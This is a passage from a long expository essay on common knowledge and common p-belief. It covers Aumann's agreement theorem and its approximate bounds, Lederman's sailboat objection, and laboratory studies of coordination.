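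Dating messages doesn't always preserve common belief. If every message is certain to arrive, a fixed number of dated messages does preserve it, because the sender of the last one expects no reply and eventually becomes confident that it has arrived. If the confirmations never end, the result depends on how common very long delays are. When they are rare enough, a sender can conclude after a long silence that her last message arrived and the reply is on its way. When they are common, she may never become confident of this. If messages also travel fast compared with how quickly Ann learns, strong common belief fails, even if each message contains everything the sender knows.

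Gonczarowski and Moses point out that their event-based common knowledge arises even when Steiner and Stewart's common belief fails, as long as Ann sends a message and it is certain to arrive. This is enough for Ann and Bob if each can act when sending or receiving the message. If they must choose simultaneously on a later day, and each would lose heavily by acting alone, they need common p-belief on that day.

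### Which notion to use

The choice depends on what people have to do, and on whether they can change their minds afterwards.

| What people need to do | Notion to check | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Act at exactly the same instant | Common knowledge | Is there a signal that everyone is certain to notice at once? |
| Act within d seconds of each other, following a plan | Interval common knowledge | Is everyone certain to get the message within d seconds of everyone else? |
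| Act at a set time on their own clocks | Timestamped common knowledge | Will everyone have the message by that reading, and how far apart can the clocks be? |
| Each do their part at some time | Eventual or event-based common knowledge | Is the message certain to arrive? |
| Do their parts in turn, without being able to undo them | Action-stamped common belief | Does each person, when acting, believe that all the others will do or have done their parts? |
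| Decide for themselves at a given moment, with a loss for acting alone | Common p-belief | Is p high enough for the payoffs at that moment? |

If messages can get lost as well as delayed, people can combine two of these notions. Gonczarowski and Moses note that common p-belief can also refer to local events. Suppose a message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost and otherwise takes between one and two hours. When the first general sends it, he is 99 percent sure that the second will receive it at some time, and when the second receives it, he knows that the first sent it. The first general when he sends the message and the second when he receives it therefore have common 0.99-belief, even though the travel time is uncertain. This is enough if each has to commit himself at his respective moment. A general who can still call off his attack at dawn also has to consider what he will believe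 then, when he may have been waiting all night for a reply.

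## Judging a disagreement between people who know each other's opinions

Common knowledge helps people act together, and it also limits how far they can disagree. A weaker approximation to it is enough to limit disagreement. Suppose Ann and Bob have a common prior, receive different information about an event X, and each form an opinion, meaning the probability they assign to X. Aumann's agreement theorem states that if it is common knowledge that Ann's opinion is r₁ and Bob's is r₂, then r₁ = r₂, however different their information.

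### Why the opinions must be equal

Let R be the event that Ann's opinion is r₁ and Bob's is r₂. If R is common knowledge, some public event F contains the true state and lies inside R. F consists of whole cells of Ann's, and in each of them she gives X a probability of r₁. The part of each cell where X is true therefore has probability r₁ times that of the cell. Adding up the cells gives

P(X and F) = r₁ × P(F)

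F is also a union of Bob's cells, so the same equation holds with r₂. Both opinions therefore equal the probability of X given F.

Knowing each other's opinions isn't enough to make Ann and Bob agree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, where Ann's cells are {a, b} and {c, d} and Bob's are {a, b, c} and {d}.

| State | Is X true? | Ann's opinion | Bob's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
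| a | Yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| b | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| c | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| d | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |

In state a, Ann and Bob know each other's opinions. But Bob cannot rule out state c, and in c Ann could not rule out state d, where Bob's opinion would be 1. Their opinions are mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, so they can differ.

The difference disappears if they talk. When Bob says that his opinion is 1/3, Ann can rule out state d. In state c she would then know that X is false, but in state a her opinion is still 1/2. When she says so, Bob can rule out c, and his opinion rises to 1/2 as well. He already knew that her opinion was 1/2, but he learns something when she doesn't change it.

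Such an exchange can take many rounds. In another of Aumann's examples, two people estimate the probability that a coin will land heads on its next toss, and they initially consider every possible bias equally likely. Each has seen one earlier toss. One saw heads and the other saw tails, so their opinions are 2/3 and 1/3. Once they share these, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If one has seen three heads and a tail and the other has seen one head and three tails, their opinions are again 2/3 and 1/3. But if neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each may give more weight to his own, and one exchange may not be enough. Aumann's theorem implies that they will keep revising until their opinions are equal. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later worked out the theory of such dialogues.

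Two people can hold the same opinion even though it doesn't reflect everything they know between them. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Ann sees one and Bob sees the other, and X is the event that the coins match. Each assigns X probability 1/2, and this is common knowledge, so exchanging opinions changes nothing, even though their two observations together determine whether the coins match.

### How far apart the opinions can be

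If the opinions are only common p-belief, they can differ, but not by much when p is high. Monderer and Samet proved in 1989 that the difference is at most 2(1 − p). Neeman's *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) lowered this bound to 1 − p, so opinions that are common 0.9-belief differ by at most 0.1. Neeman's bound also limits the difference when p is 1/2 or less, where the older bound allows any difference.

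For the proof, suppose R is common p-belief, with p above zero, and let F be the evident p-belief event that makes R common p-belief. Let F₁ be the set of states where Ann p-believes F, and F₂ the set where Bob does.

1. **Ann's opinion is r₁ throughout F₁.** If she p-believes F, her cell contains a state in F, where she p-believes R. Her beliefs are the same throughout the cell, so she p-believes R in all of it. The cell must then contain a state where her opinion is r₁, which means that it is r₁ in the whole cell. Averaging over the cells in F₁ gives P(X given F₁) = r₁. In the same way, P(X given F₂) = r₂.
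2. **F₁ and F₂ mostly overlap.** Ann gives F a probability of at least p in every cell of F₁, and F lies inside F₂. So P(F₂ given F₁) is at least p, and by the same argument so is P(F₁ given F₂).
3. **The overlap ties the opinions together.** Let m be the probability of X given both F₁ and F₂. The overlap makes up at least a fraction p of F₁. If X is false in the rest of F₁, r₁ is still at least pm. If X is true in all the rest, r₁ is at most pm + (1 − p). The same limits apply to r₂.

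Both opinions therefore lie between pm and pm + (1 − p), so they differ by at most 1 − p. If we use only the fact that each opinion is within 1 − p of m, we get the looser bound of 2(1 − p), because one opinion could be 1 − p above m and the other 1 − p below.

Neeman uses an example with three states to show that no smaller bound holds in general. For p = 0.9, the states have weights 1, 9 and 1. Person 1's cells are {1, 2} and {3}, person 2's cells are {1} and {2, 3}, and X is true in states 1 and 2.

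| State | Probability | Is X true? | Person 1's opinion | Person 2's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/11 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9/11 | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1/11 | No | 0 | 0.9 |

Person 1 always knows whether X is true, while person 2 knows only in state 1. In state 2, person 1 cannot rule out state 1 and person 2 cannot rule out state 3, but each gives state 2 a probability of 9/10. Therefore {2} is an evident 0.9-belief event. It is also the only state in which the opinions are 1 and 0.9, so these opinions are common 0.9-belief there, although neither person knows the other's opinion. The opinions differ by 0.1, the maximum that the bound allows.

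Pacuit and Yang show in a lemma that if people's opinions are common p-belief for some p above zero, then the people actually hold those opinions, because each person knows her own. The common p-belief about a noticeboard, by contrast, could be mistaken.

The bound also limits the values of p for which two differing opinions can be common p-belief. If Ann and Bob have a common prior and process information correctly, and Ann's opinion is 0.9 while Bob's is 0.3, their opinions are not common p-belief for any p above 0.4.

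### Why agreement needs less than coordination

The agreement proof uses only averages over F₁ and F₂, each of which can contain many cells, so a serious doubt in one unlikely cell has little effect. A general's decision to attack, by contrast, depends on the probabilities in a single cell.

Agreement therefore needs only weak common p-belief, which lets people ignore some of their information. Geanakoplos introduced the notion in 1994 under the name "weakly p-common knowledge", and Morris gives a test for it. R is weak common p-belief in a state if there are two events F₁ and F₂ that both contain the state, such that:

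- F₁ consists of whole cells of Ann's and F₂ of whole cells of Bob's,
- each of the two events has probability at least p given the other, and
- R has probability at least p given F₁, and also given F₂.

Since F₁ and F₂ can both be the set of all states, any event with prior probability at least p is weak common p-belief at every state.

Morris's chain without a last state shows how much this matters. Let X be true in the odd-numbered states. The lower state in each cell is slightly more likely, and it is the odd one in person 1's cells and the even one in person 2's. Person 1's opinion is therefore about 0.5025 everywhere except in state 0, and person 2's is always about 0.4975. The event R that they hold these two opinions is false only in state 0, so it is the event that was never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Neeman's bound would therefore allow their opinions to differ by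 about 0.5. But R has probability 0.99, so it is weak common 0.99-belief, which guarantees a difference of at most 0.02. The actual difference is about 0.005.

The bound for weak common p-belief is 2(1 − p). The proof changes only because Ann may now be ignoring the information that determines her own opinion, so her opinion need not be r₁ throughout F₁. R and F₂ each have probability at least p given F₁, but we can guarantee only 2p − 1 for both together, as with the ten-sided die. We therefore restrict F₁ and F₂ to the cells where the opinions are r₁ and r₂, and replace p with 2p − 1 in step 3, which gives 1 − (2p − 1) = 2(1 − p).

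Weak common p-belief about opinions can be mistaken. In state 0 of the chain, person 1's opinion is 0 and the real difference is almost 0.5. R is false there but is still weak common 0.99-belief. So anyone who applies the weak test to an actual disagreement must check separately that the people hold the opinions in question.

### Why people with a common prior have little reason to bet

The same reasoning limits trade based on differences of opinion. Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth between 0 and 1. Ann expects it to be worth at least q₁, and Bob expects it to be worth at most q₂, where q₂ < q₁. Both would expect to gain if Bob sold it to Ann at a price in between. Morris shows that if it is weak common p-belief that they hold these expectations, q₁ − q₂ is at most 2(1 − p). For an asset worth up to $100 and p = 0.99, the expected gains from trade total at most $2, so a brokerage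 fee above $2 would remove any reason to trade. But the limit grows with the stakes, and for an asset worth up to $1 million, Ann and Bob could still expect to gain up to $20,000 between them.

At p = 1, the expected gain disappears. Bob's willingness to sell is evidence about what he knows, and Ann has to consider it before she buys. The result doesn't rule out trade for other reasons, such as Bob needing cash or wanting to reduce his risk.

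If people trade on differences of opinion, someone may be making a mistake. Morris notes that in equilibrium, risk-neutral people with a common prior trade only if there was some chance from the start that one of them is irrational. Even then, weak common p-belief that both are rational prevents trade if p is high enough and there is at least a small transaction cost.

Morris also proves a partial converse for events that have positive probability, contain finitely many states and combine facts that one person or the other can settle. If there is no state in which such an event is weak common p-belief, there is some quantity between 0 and 1 about which the two people's expectations differ by (1 − p)/2 throughout the event. With p = 0.9, one expects 0.525 and the other 0.475. Because their expectations differ, there is a bet that both would like to make.

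### Ranges of opinion and noisy reports

People rarely know each other's opinions exactly. With continuous signals, any exact pair of opinions typically has probability zero, so a theorem about exact opinions is of little use. In their June 2026 paper, Pawlowitsch and colleagues therefore work with ranges of opinions. They use (δ, ε)-common knowledge on an event B, where δ limits how badly people's cells fit B, and ε limits how much of B lies outside the event in question.

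Suppose it is (δ, ε)-common knowledge that Ann's opinion lies in one range and Bob's in another, and 3δ + 2ε is at most 1. Then the gap between the two ranges, if they don't overlap, is at most

(2δ + ε)/(1 + δ)

If both errors are zero, the ranges must overlap. For example, two people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that one of them puts the chance of rain between 70 and 80 percent and the other puts it between 30 and 50 percent.

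The new notion and weak common p-belief can be converted into each other:

- If δ is at most 1/3 and δ + 2ε is at most 1, (δ, ε)-common knowledge implies weak common p-belief with p = (1 − max(δ, ε))/(1 + δ).
- Weak common p-belief implies (δ, ε)-common knowledge with δ = ε = (1 − p)/p.

Neither formula can be improved on its own, but converting in one direction and then back loses precision, lowering p to 2p − 1. For example, weak common 0.99-belief becomes (δ, ε)-common knowledge with δ and ε both about 0.0101, and converting that back gives only weak common 0.98-belief.

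This generality comes with a looser bound. In Neeman's three-state example, the best choice for B is the set of all three states. Then δ is 0 and ε is 2/11, so the formula allows a difference of about 0.18, while the actual difference and Neeman's bound are both 0.1. But the new notion also works with continuous signals, which the results on weak common p-belief did not cover.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues also study people who keep telling each other their current forecasts of some quantity but hear them imperfectly. If the noise in each report has a variance of at most ε, the average squared difference between their forecasts in the long run is at most

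2 × √(ε × the variance of the quantity)

The shape of the noise doesn't matter. Suppose two people forecast a temperature whose standard deviation is 10 degrees, and the noise in their reports has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The average squared difference between their forecasts is then at most 2, so the typical difference is at most about 1.4 degrees. Making the reports ten times more precise lowers this limit only to about 0.45 degrees, though the forecasts may be much closer than either limit. Small errors in communication still do much less harm here than in the email game.

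Uncertain timing need not undermine agreement either, since Gonczarowski and Moses prove an agreement theorem for their event-based common knowledge.

### Beliefs that are not ordinary probabilities

In November 2025, Pacuit and Yang asked which properties of probability the approximate theorem needs. They replace probabilities with plausibility measures, which rank events by how plausible they are but need not use numbers and may leave some events incomparable. This framework covers probability as a special case, along with several other formal models of belief.

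Measuring the difference between two opinions requires a way to add plausibilities, and therefore to subtract them. Given this, Pacuit and Yang show that the agreement bound is equivalent to a condition that doesn't mention knowledge or common belief. In terms of probability, the condition is that if two events each have probability at least p given the other, then the probabilities of any third event given each of them differ by at most 1 − p. Steps 2 and 3 of the proof above established this for F₁ and F₂.

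The theorem holds under either of two sets of assumptions. One includes a form of multiplication, like the rule that the probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The other does without multiplication but requires that certain plausibilities can always be compared. Neither set implies the other. The models covered include lexicographic probabilities, which use a series of distributions so that people can still compare events to which the first distribution gives probability zero. The theorem typically fails or becomes trivial for models that don't meet the conditions.

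### When the bounds fail

All these bounds depend on the common prior. Step 3 of the proof compares both opinions with m, the probability of X in the overlap. If Ann and Bob have different priors, they can have different values of m, and the bounds no longer limit how far apart their opinions can be. In the simplest case, neither has any information, and it is common knowledge that her prior for X is 0.9 and his is 0.2. They can then agree to disagree indefinitely, and each can expect to gain from a bet.

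People whose priors are almost the same can still disagree widely when their opinions are common knowledge. Suppose Ann and Bob both give a fire alarm a probability of 0.01. Ann's prior gives 0.009 to an alarm with a fire and 0.001 to a false alarm, while Bob's has these numbers the other way round. Their priors are otherwise identical, so they differ by at most 0.008 on any event. But if the alarm goes off in front of both of them, Ann gives a fire a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, and this is common knowledge. The bounds hold approximately only if the priors are close conditional on the event that people have learned, which may have been very unlikely.

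The equilibrium results for coordination, however, don't need a common prior. Two generals with different priors can attack together if each is confident enough that the other will attack, even if they openly disagree about the enemy's strength.

Some errors in reasoning can also undermine the theorem. Geanakoplos works out exactly which errors leave the theorem and related results about speculation intact. Ruling out agreement to disagree requires the weakest conditions, ruling out common knowledge that people are speculating requires stronger ones, and ruling out speculation in equilibrium requires the strongest. Even these are weaker than requiring each person's information to form a partition. People who make certain errors may therefore bet against each other even though they cannot agree to disagree.

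An open disagreement between two people doesn't by itself show which assumption has failed. Aumann mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think, so they could still disagree even with a common prior. Which assumption has failed matters for methods such as the Delphi technique, which tries to reconcile experts' estimates. Aumann argues that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect way of exchanging information, but not if the differences come from the priors.

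## Applying the tests to real people

Real people, unlike the people in the models, don't draw every conclusion that their information allows. One objection is that they couldn't, because common knowledge has infinitely many levels and a mind is finite. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, quotes the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who wrote that common belief "obviously cannot represent people's mental states" for this reason. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson object that people would have to make an infinite series of checks to establish that they have common knowledge, and a conversation is too short for that.

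Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, is not persuaded by this objection, because finite minds routinely handle infinite notions. Anyone who understands that a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number has grasped infinitely many numbers at once. Barwise's circular definition does the same for common knowledge, so there is no list to work through.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker thinks that believing all the levels is easier than believing only some, because someone who believed six levels but not the seventh would have to keep in mind a contrived situation in which only the seventh fails. Lederman's doctoral dissertation, also titled *Uncommon Knowledge*, has a good answer. For every number above 100 trillion, Lederman thinks there might be exactly that many stars, but he has never pictured most of these possibilities. People can leave a possibility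 open without representing it, so stopping at six levels needs no special effort. The finiteness of minds therefore doesn't show whether people have common knowledge.

### One shared basis

In Lewis's account, people get all these levels of belief from one state of affairs that everyone can recognize, called the basis. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, reconstructed this account formally, and Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, give a compact version of their conditions. Let A be the basis, for example that a student announced in front of Ann and Bob that the instructor will be late, and let B be the claim that he will be late.

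1. If A holds, everyone has reason to believe that it does.
2. Anyone who has reason to believe A has reason to believe that the others do too.
3. Anyone who has reason to believe A has reason to believe B.
4. People share standards of reasoning. If A gives a person reason to believe something, she has reason to believe that it does the same for the others.

Suppose the announcement happens. By conditions 1 and 3, Ann has reason to believe that the instructor will be late. By condition 2, she has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe the announcement happened, and by condition 4, that he therefore has reason to believe the instructor will be late. Since the announcement gives her reason to believe this conclusion about Bob, she can apply condition 4 again to infer that Bob has reason to believe that she has reason to believe the instructor will be late, and so on without end. She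 only has *reasons* for all these beliefs, so she need not form any she has no use for.

Lewis's account is close to common p-belief. If we read "has reason to believe" as "p-believes", condition 1 makes A an evident p-belief event, and conditions 1 and 3 together imply that A is contained in Bᵖ(B). Conditions 2 and 4 then follow in the models of the earlier sections, because anyone who p-believes an event also p-believes any event that contains it. Conditions 1 and 3 are therefore the test for common p-belief. Lewis's own notion is more flexible, since a reason need not have a numerical strength.

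### What people infer from a public event

De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people infer higher levels from a public event. In their first study, 60 participants read stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In the public version of one story, the two are talking in their garden when a car crashes in front of them. In the asymmetrical version, only Edward is in the garden, and Sally's roommate phones her to say that a car crashed and that Edward saw it. In the reciprocal version, the roommate also tells Edward about the phone call.

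Participants rated, on a scale up to 100, how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts. For the public version, the average rating was 87.7 for the thought that a crash had happened, and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 for thoughts with two, four and six embedded levels, such as "Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash". In the other versions, participants gave much lower ratings to the levels the story didn't support.

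The researchers then presented a thought with 18 levels, which nobody could follow, and asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with. One thought that Edward and Sally knew all the levels, however many there were, one thought they didn't, and one had no idea. For the public event, 63.3 percent agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3 percent for the asymmetrical version. In a second study, 57 participants saw cartoons of two library guards who see a student spill coffee. When the guards could see each other watching, 89.5 percent accepted the 18-level thought, compared with 17.5 percent when neither could see the other.

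These results support the idea of a shared basis. Participants can't have derived the 18th level from the 17th, so they must have relied on something about the event. But they also credited the characters with knowledge the characters couldn't have. When neither guard could see the other, the average ratings for embedded thoughts were between 30 and 36, although they should have been close to zero. The researchers made the same kind of mistake. Two of the three assumed that one kind of information supported two embedded levels when it didn't, and by the time the third noticed, the study had no question to distinguish private from reciprocal information.

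The participants were judging fictional characters, with nothing at stake. They may have accepted the long sentence by a rough rule that people who see something together know "all of that", without being ready to risk anything on the 18th level or even the third. De Freitas and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "common knowledge" to include credible common belief, and cite common p-belief as an example. Their data therefore can't show whether people perceive exact common knowledge or common p-belief.

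### The sailboat

Lederman's objection would apply even to people with unlimited reasoning ability. He imagines two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, in a game show. They can see each other's faces and a stage. The hosts first show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with a boat chosen at random from many sizes. Each player has a button. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both press, each wins $1,000. Otherwise, anyone who presses pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall.

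If anything is ever out in the open between two people, it is that this mast is taller than 100 cm. Lederman argues that it is nevertheless not common knowledge. He has three premises:

- Each player knows whatever follows logically from what that player knows, at least where it matters for the argument.
- If the mast looks a certain height to a player, then for all that player knows, it is that height.
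- If the mast looks a certain height to one player, then for all that player knows, it looks 3 percent shorter to the other.

The last premise rests on studies of perception. Lederman supposes that people comparing two masts that differ by 3 percent get the answer right only 80 percent of the time, which is roughly what experiments have found for similar tasks. The exact figure doesn't matter, as long as it isn't zero. The hosts have publicly explained all this to both players and announced that both are ideal reasoners. So anyone who thinks that public information is common knowledge among ideal reasoners has to accept that the premises are common knowledge.

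Now suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. For all he knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew, it would look about 282 cm tall to Roman. If it did, then for all he knew, it would look about 274 cm tall to her. Each step takes off another 3 percent, and 37 steps lead to

300 × 0.97³⁷ ≈ 97 cm

One more step, using the second premise, leads to a case where the mast is actually only 97 cm tall. Level-38 knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm therefore fails, and so does common knowledge.

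This is the chain test from earlier, applied to how things look. As with uncertain timing, tiny differences add up until they reach a state where the claim is false, but here nobody has to send a message or watch a clock. In Lederman's model, anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it, unlike the man who judged the temperature by feel. The players are only slightly ignorant of *each other's* impressions. The argument also works for justified belief in place of knowledge, so Lederman concludes that the players lack common belief as well as common knowledge.

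Lederman then extends the argument from heights to kinds of things. By varying width, curvature and color a little at each step, one can get from a sailboat to a piece of canvas hanging from a pole, from spoken words to animal noises, or even from Roman to a rock. Rocks know nothing, so if the chain reaches a state where Roman is a rock, he and Columba have no common knowledge of anything. Lederman admits that these versions need demanding assumptions about what is public, which ordinary people may never meet. He offers them as a reason to doubt that people ever have common knowledge, not as a proof that they don't.

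### Does the argument reach common p-belief?

Lederman thinks that it does, if the players can be commonly certain of how their impressions vary. The deletion procedure shows for which values of p he is right. Suppose a wide range of heights is about equally likely, and each player thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the mast looks at least 3 percent shorter to the other. With p just above 0.8, the procedure first deletes impressions of about 100 cm or less. A player whose impression is up to 3 percent above the deleted range then thinks there is at least a 0.2 probability that the other's impression is in that range, so the procedure deletes her impression too. After about 37 rounds, the deletions reach 300 cm. With a lower p, each round extends the deletions by less, but they continue for any p above 1/2, because each player thinks it about 50 percent likely that the mast looks shorter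 to the other.

Below 1/2 the deletions soon stop, and Lederman's players need much less than that. If q is the probability that the mast is tall enough and the other player presses, pressing is worthwhile when

1,000q ≥ 100(1 − q)

or when q is at least 1/11, about 0.09. A player to whom the mast looks 110 cm tall is almost sure that it is taller than 100 cm, and gives a probability of about one half to its looking at least as tall to the other. "The mast is taller than 100 cm and looks at least 110 cm tall to both" is therefore an evident 0.49-belief event. So there is an equilibrium in which both players press whenever it occurs. With the payoffs in the story, common p-belief explains very well why Roman and Columba press their buttons.

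Common p-belief does worse if the hosts raise the penalty to $4,000. The threshold is then 0.8, as in the attack game with M = 4, and careful reasoners never press, however tall the mast is. Lederman could fairly object that almost anyone would press for a mast three times as tall as the test. A defender of common p-belief has to give the same answer as in the email game, that people don't carry out 37 rounds of reasoning or don't expect others to.

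The result also depends on which boats the hosts own. Suppose they own only two, with masts of 50 and 300 cm, and the players know this. A player who sees the taller boat is practically certain which one it is, and practically certain that the other player can tell too. The players have common p-belief for any p up to almost 1, because there are no boats of in-between heights to link the two sizes. In-between cases are also uncommon in the extended arguments. Something halfway between a street carnival and an ordinary street is rare, and something halfway between a person and a rock is rarer still. A chain through such states is enough to prevent common knowledge, but common p-belief depends on how likely those states are.

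Another of Lederman's complaints about common p-belief doesn't depend on the sailboat's height. The theorems that make the notion important usually assume that people are commonly *certain* of a great deal, such as each other's priors and rationality. If common certainty is as rare as he thinks, these theorems can't show that common p-belief matters among real people, and he knows of no good argument for its importance that assumes only common p-belief. Part of this can be answered, since a modeler can include doubts about payoffs or about what others have seen as extra states, and the unraveling in the email game needed only weak common belief in rationality. But the modeler still has to supply the list of states and the prior, and no real group has common certainty of those.

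### Other accounts of what is public

Several philosophers have tried to defend common knowledge against Lederman's sailboat objection. Thomason regards the objection as a form of skepticism, which calls for a philosophical remedy and not a technical one. According to Sbardolini, the idea behind this reply is that whether a person knows something depends on the context and the risks. I know that I have hands, although I couldn't refute someone who seriously suggested that I was dreaming. Similarly, people may know what others know if no unusual possibility is relevant. Daniel Immerman rejects the premise about 3 percent differences more directly. As Sbardolini summarizes his reply, people sometimes know that things look a certain way and could not look any other way.

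These replies are more convincing for carnivals than for masts. The same mast constantly looks slightly different in height to different people, say 291 cm to one and 300 cm to another, so it would be strange to call this a skeptical fantasy. The end of the chain seems fantastic, but each step toward it is ordinary.

Sbardolini instead accepts that the arguments succeed against ordinary people. On this view, ideally rational people are a different kind of being. They aren't ignorant of each other's impressions and can have common knowledge, and the theories that assume it are about them. Sbardolini concedes that such theories don't predict what we do, though they may still help us understand what it is for a group to be rational. But accepting the arguments for ordinary people means accepting that an actual committee or crew can't rely on common knowledge.

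Bozdag and Roy propose that what is public is what people have common knowledge of in Lewis's sense, and that the sailboat example doesn't rule out this kind of common knowledge. Roman can't rule out that the mast is 291 cm tall, but he has no reason to believe that it is. He does have reason to believe that *if* it were 291 cm tall, Columba would have reason to think it might be 282. Since he has no reason to accept the "if" part, he can't conclude that Columba has reason to think this. The chain of possibilities that the players can't rule out therefore continues below 100 cm, but at every level they still have reason to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

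This explains why the mast's height seems public even though common knowledge fails. But Bozdag and Roy assume that the scene on the stage is a suitable basis. They show that Lewis's conditions are consistent with Lederman's premises, but not that people looking at a boat must meet them. The reasons in their account also can't be probabilities above 1/2, because the four conditions would then amount to the test for common p-belief, and the deletion procedure showed that no basis passes that test when the range of heights is wide. Without some measure of how strong such reasons are, it is hard to tell when they are good enough for a decision in which acting alone would turn out badly.

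### Does common knowledge require certainty?

A much shorter argument against common knowledge requires no facts about perception. As the daydreaming example showed, one person's slightest doubt rules out common knowledge. In real life, nobody can be absolutely certain that everybody was listening, understood what they heard and noticed the others doing so, and therefore nothing is ever common knowledge.

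One reply is that knowledge doesn't require certainty. Most philosophers would agree that Ann can know Bob heard the announcement even if she wouldn't bet her life on it. If so, a slight doubt is compatible with knowledge at every level, and the argument fails as it stands. But in the models, such a doubt is compatible with knowledge only if we leave out the state where Bob was daydreaming. When a mistake would have serious consequences, it is better to include that state and use common p-belief.

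Common p-belief isn't always attainable either, as uncertain timing showed, so anyone persuaded by the certainty argument still needs to check the probabilities in each case.

### Relying on experience

If people often lack common knowledge, something else must explain how they act together. Lederman's explanation is that they have seen what others do in similar situations. An example in his dissertation shows how this could be enough. An angel visits each of the two generals separately and truthfully tells him that the other will attack. Neither knows that the other has had a visitor, but each has an excellent reason to attack, because he needs only a belief about what the other will do.

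Real people have a lot of experience coordinating with each other. They pass on the pavement without colliding and hand over bowls of soup without dropping them. In Lederman's account, they have learned that people tend to do their part when an action is obviously best for everyone and each has seen the other looking at the relevant thing. It is hard to say exactly which similarities between situations they respond to, but it is equally hard to say how we recognize which way to turn an unfamiliar doorknob, and we clearly do that from experience. People who deal with each other repeatedly can also learn one another's habits directly.

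This explanation is plausible for everyday life, and it addresses a question that common knowledge leaves open. Even with full common knowledge that the enemy is unprepared, a general can't infer which of the two equilibria his colleague expects, but he might infer it from past attacks. The explanation is less helpful for new situations with high stakes, where people may disagree about which past cases are similar. It also conflicts with common p-belief less than it first appears to. Experience can supply the probability that a general's colleague will attack after receiving a message, and we can use common p-belief to check whether that expectation would survive if both generals thought carefully about each other's reasons. If it wouldn't, the habit of attacking is safe only as long as neither general reasons that carefully.

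### Coordination in the laboratory

Pinker's group has also studied what people do when they have to act. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, compared how often people attempt a risky joint action with different kinds of knowledge. In one task, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, the participant is a baker who must decide whether to make hot dog buns. This pays off only if the butcher makes hot dogs, which he does only when the price is high enough. There were four conditions:

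- **Private knowledge.** A messenger tells the baker the price, but doesn't tell the butcher.
- **Shared knowledge.** The messenger tells both, and the baker knows this, but the butcher doesn't know that the baker knows.
- **Shared knowledge with one more level.** The butcher also knows that the messenger will tell the baker, but not that the baker will hear about the butcher.
- **Common knowledge.** A loudspeaker announces the price to everyone.

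About 10 percent of participants with private knowledge took the risk, compared with just under half of those with either kind of shared knowledge. The share was highest after the loudspeaker announcement. De Freitas and colleagues report the same pattern in a hunting version, where people were more willing to hunt large prey when a public smoke signal had revealed it than when they had learned of it through a series of one-way messages.

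The researchers conclude that people treat common knowledge as a category of its own. The results do show that people care about more than whether the other person has the information. If that were all that mattered, a messenger who told both of them would have worked as well as the loudspeaker.

But a surprising number of people took the risk with shared knowledge. Nearly half of the bakers made buns in the first shared condition, where the butcher knows the price but has no idea whether the baker does. The butcher is then in much the same position as a baker with private knowledge, and only one in ten bakers with private knowledge took the risk. A baker who expected butchers to be just as cautious should have stayed out, unless the possible gain was many times the loss. Perhaps the bakers who went ahead didn't think about the butcher's view of them, or thought he knew more than he did,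 as participants did with the library guards. Lederman cites other experiments in which distracted people tend to make the same kind of error, coordinating when they shouldn't.

The loudspeaker adds every further level of knowledge, makes each player more confident of what the other believes, and is the kind of event after which people usually act together. Someone who reasons through only two levels of knowledge would prefer it to the messenger, and so would someone who responds to common p-belief or follows habit. The stories also stipulate who knows what, so participants had no small probabilities to weigh. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the effects of common p-belief, common knowledge, and a few levels of knowledge.

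The email game is more informative, because players can have many levels of knowledge without common p-belief, and careful players should never take the risky action. According to Lederman's dissertation, which cites a review by the economist Colin Camerer, people in laboratory experiments do take it, though less often than when they can communicate openly. The dissertation also concludes from experiments by Heinemann and colleagues that people find it somewhat harder to coordinate without public information, but not nearly as hard as the theory predicts.

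This counts against using common p-belief to *predict* what ordinary people do, at least if we also assume that they reason without limit. It doesn't show what they use instead. They may count a few levels and consider that enough, reason only one or two steps, or treat the exchange like an ordinary conversation, in which several confirmations are plenty. Lederman favors the last explanation. He suggests that people coordinate a little less in the email game because they notice something odd about it, and some of them compare it to something other than an ordinary conversation.

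A better test would vary the two quantities in opposite directions.

| Comparison | Levels of knowledge | Highest p for common p-belief |
|---|---|---|
| From messenger to loudspeaker | Rise | Rises |
| From few to many messages in the email game | Rise | Stays just below 1/2 |
| From a single message to endless confirmations | Rise | Falls from 0.99 to just below 1/2 |

The test in the last row uses messages that get lost 1 percent of the time. One group would play the attack game with a single message and no reply, and another with automatic confirmations. If people respond to levels of knowledge, the second group should attack together more often once a few messages have arrived, whereas the first group should do so more often if people respond to common p-belief. To rule out habit, the players would need some practice with both systems, since most of them will be used to finding confirmations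 reassuring.
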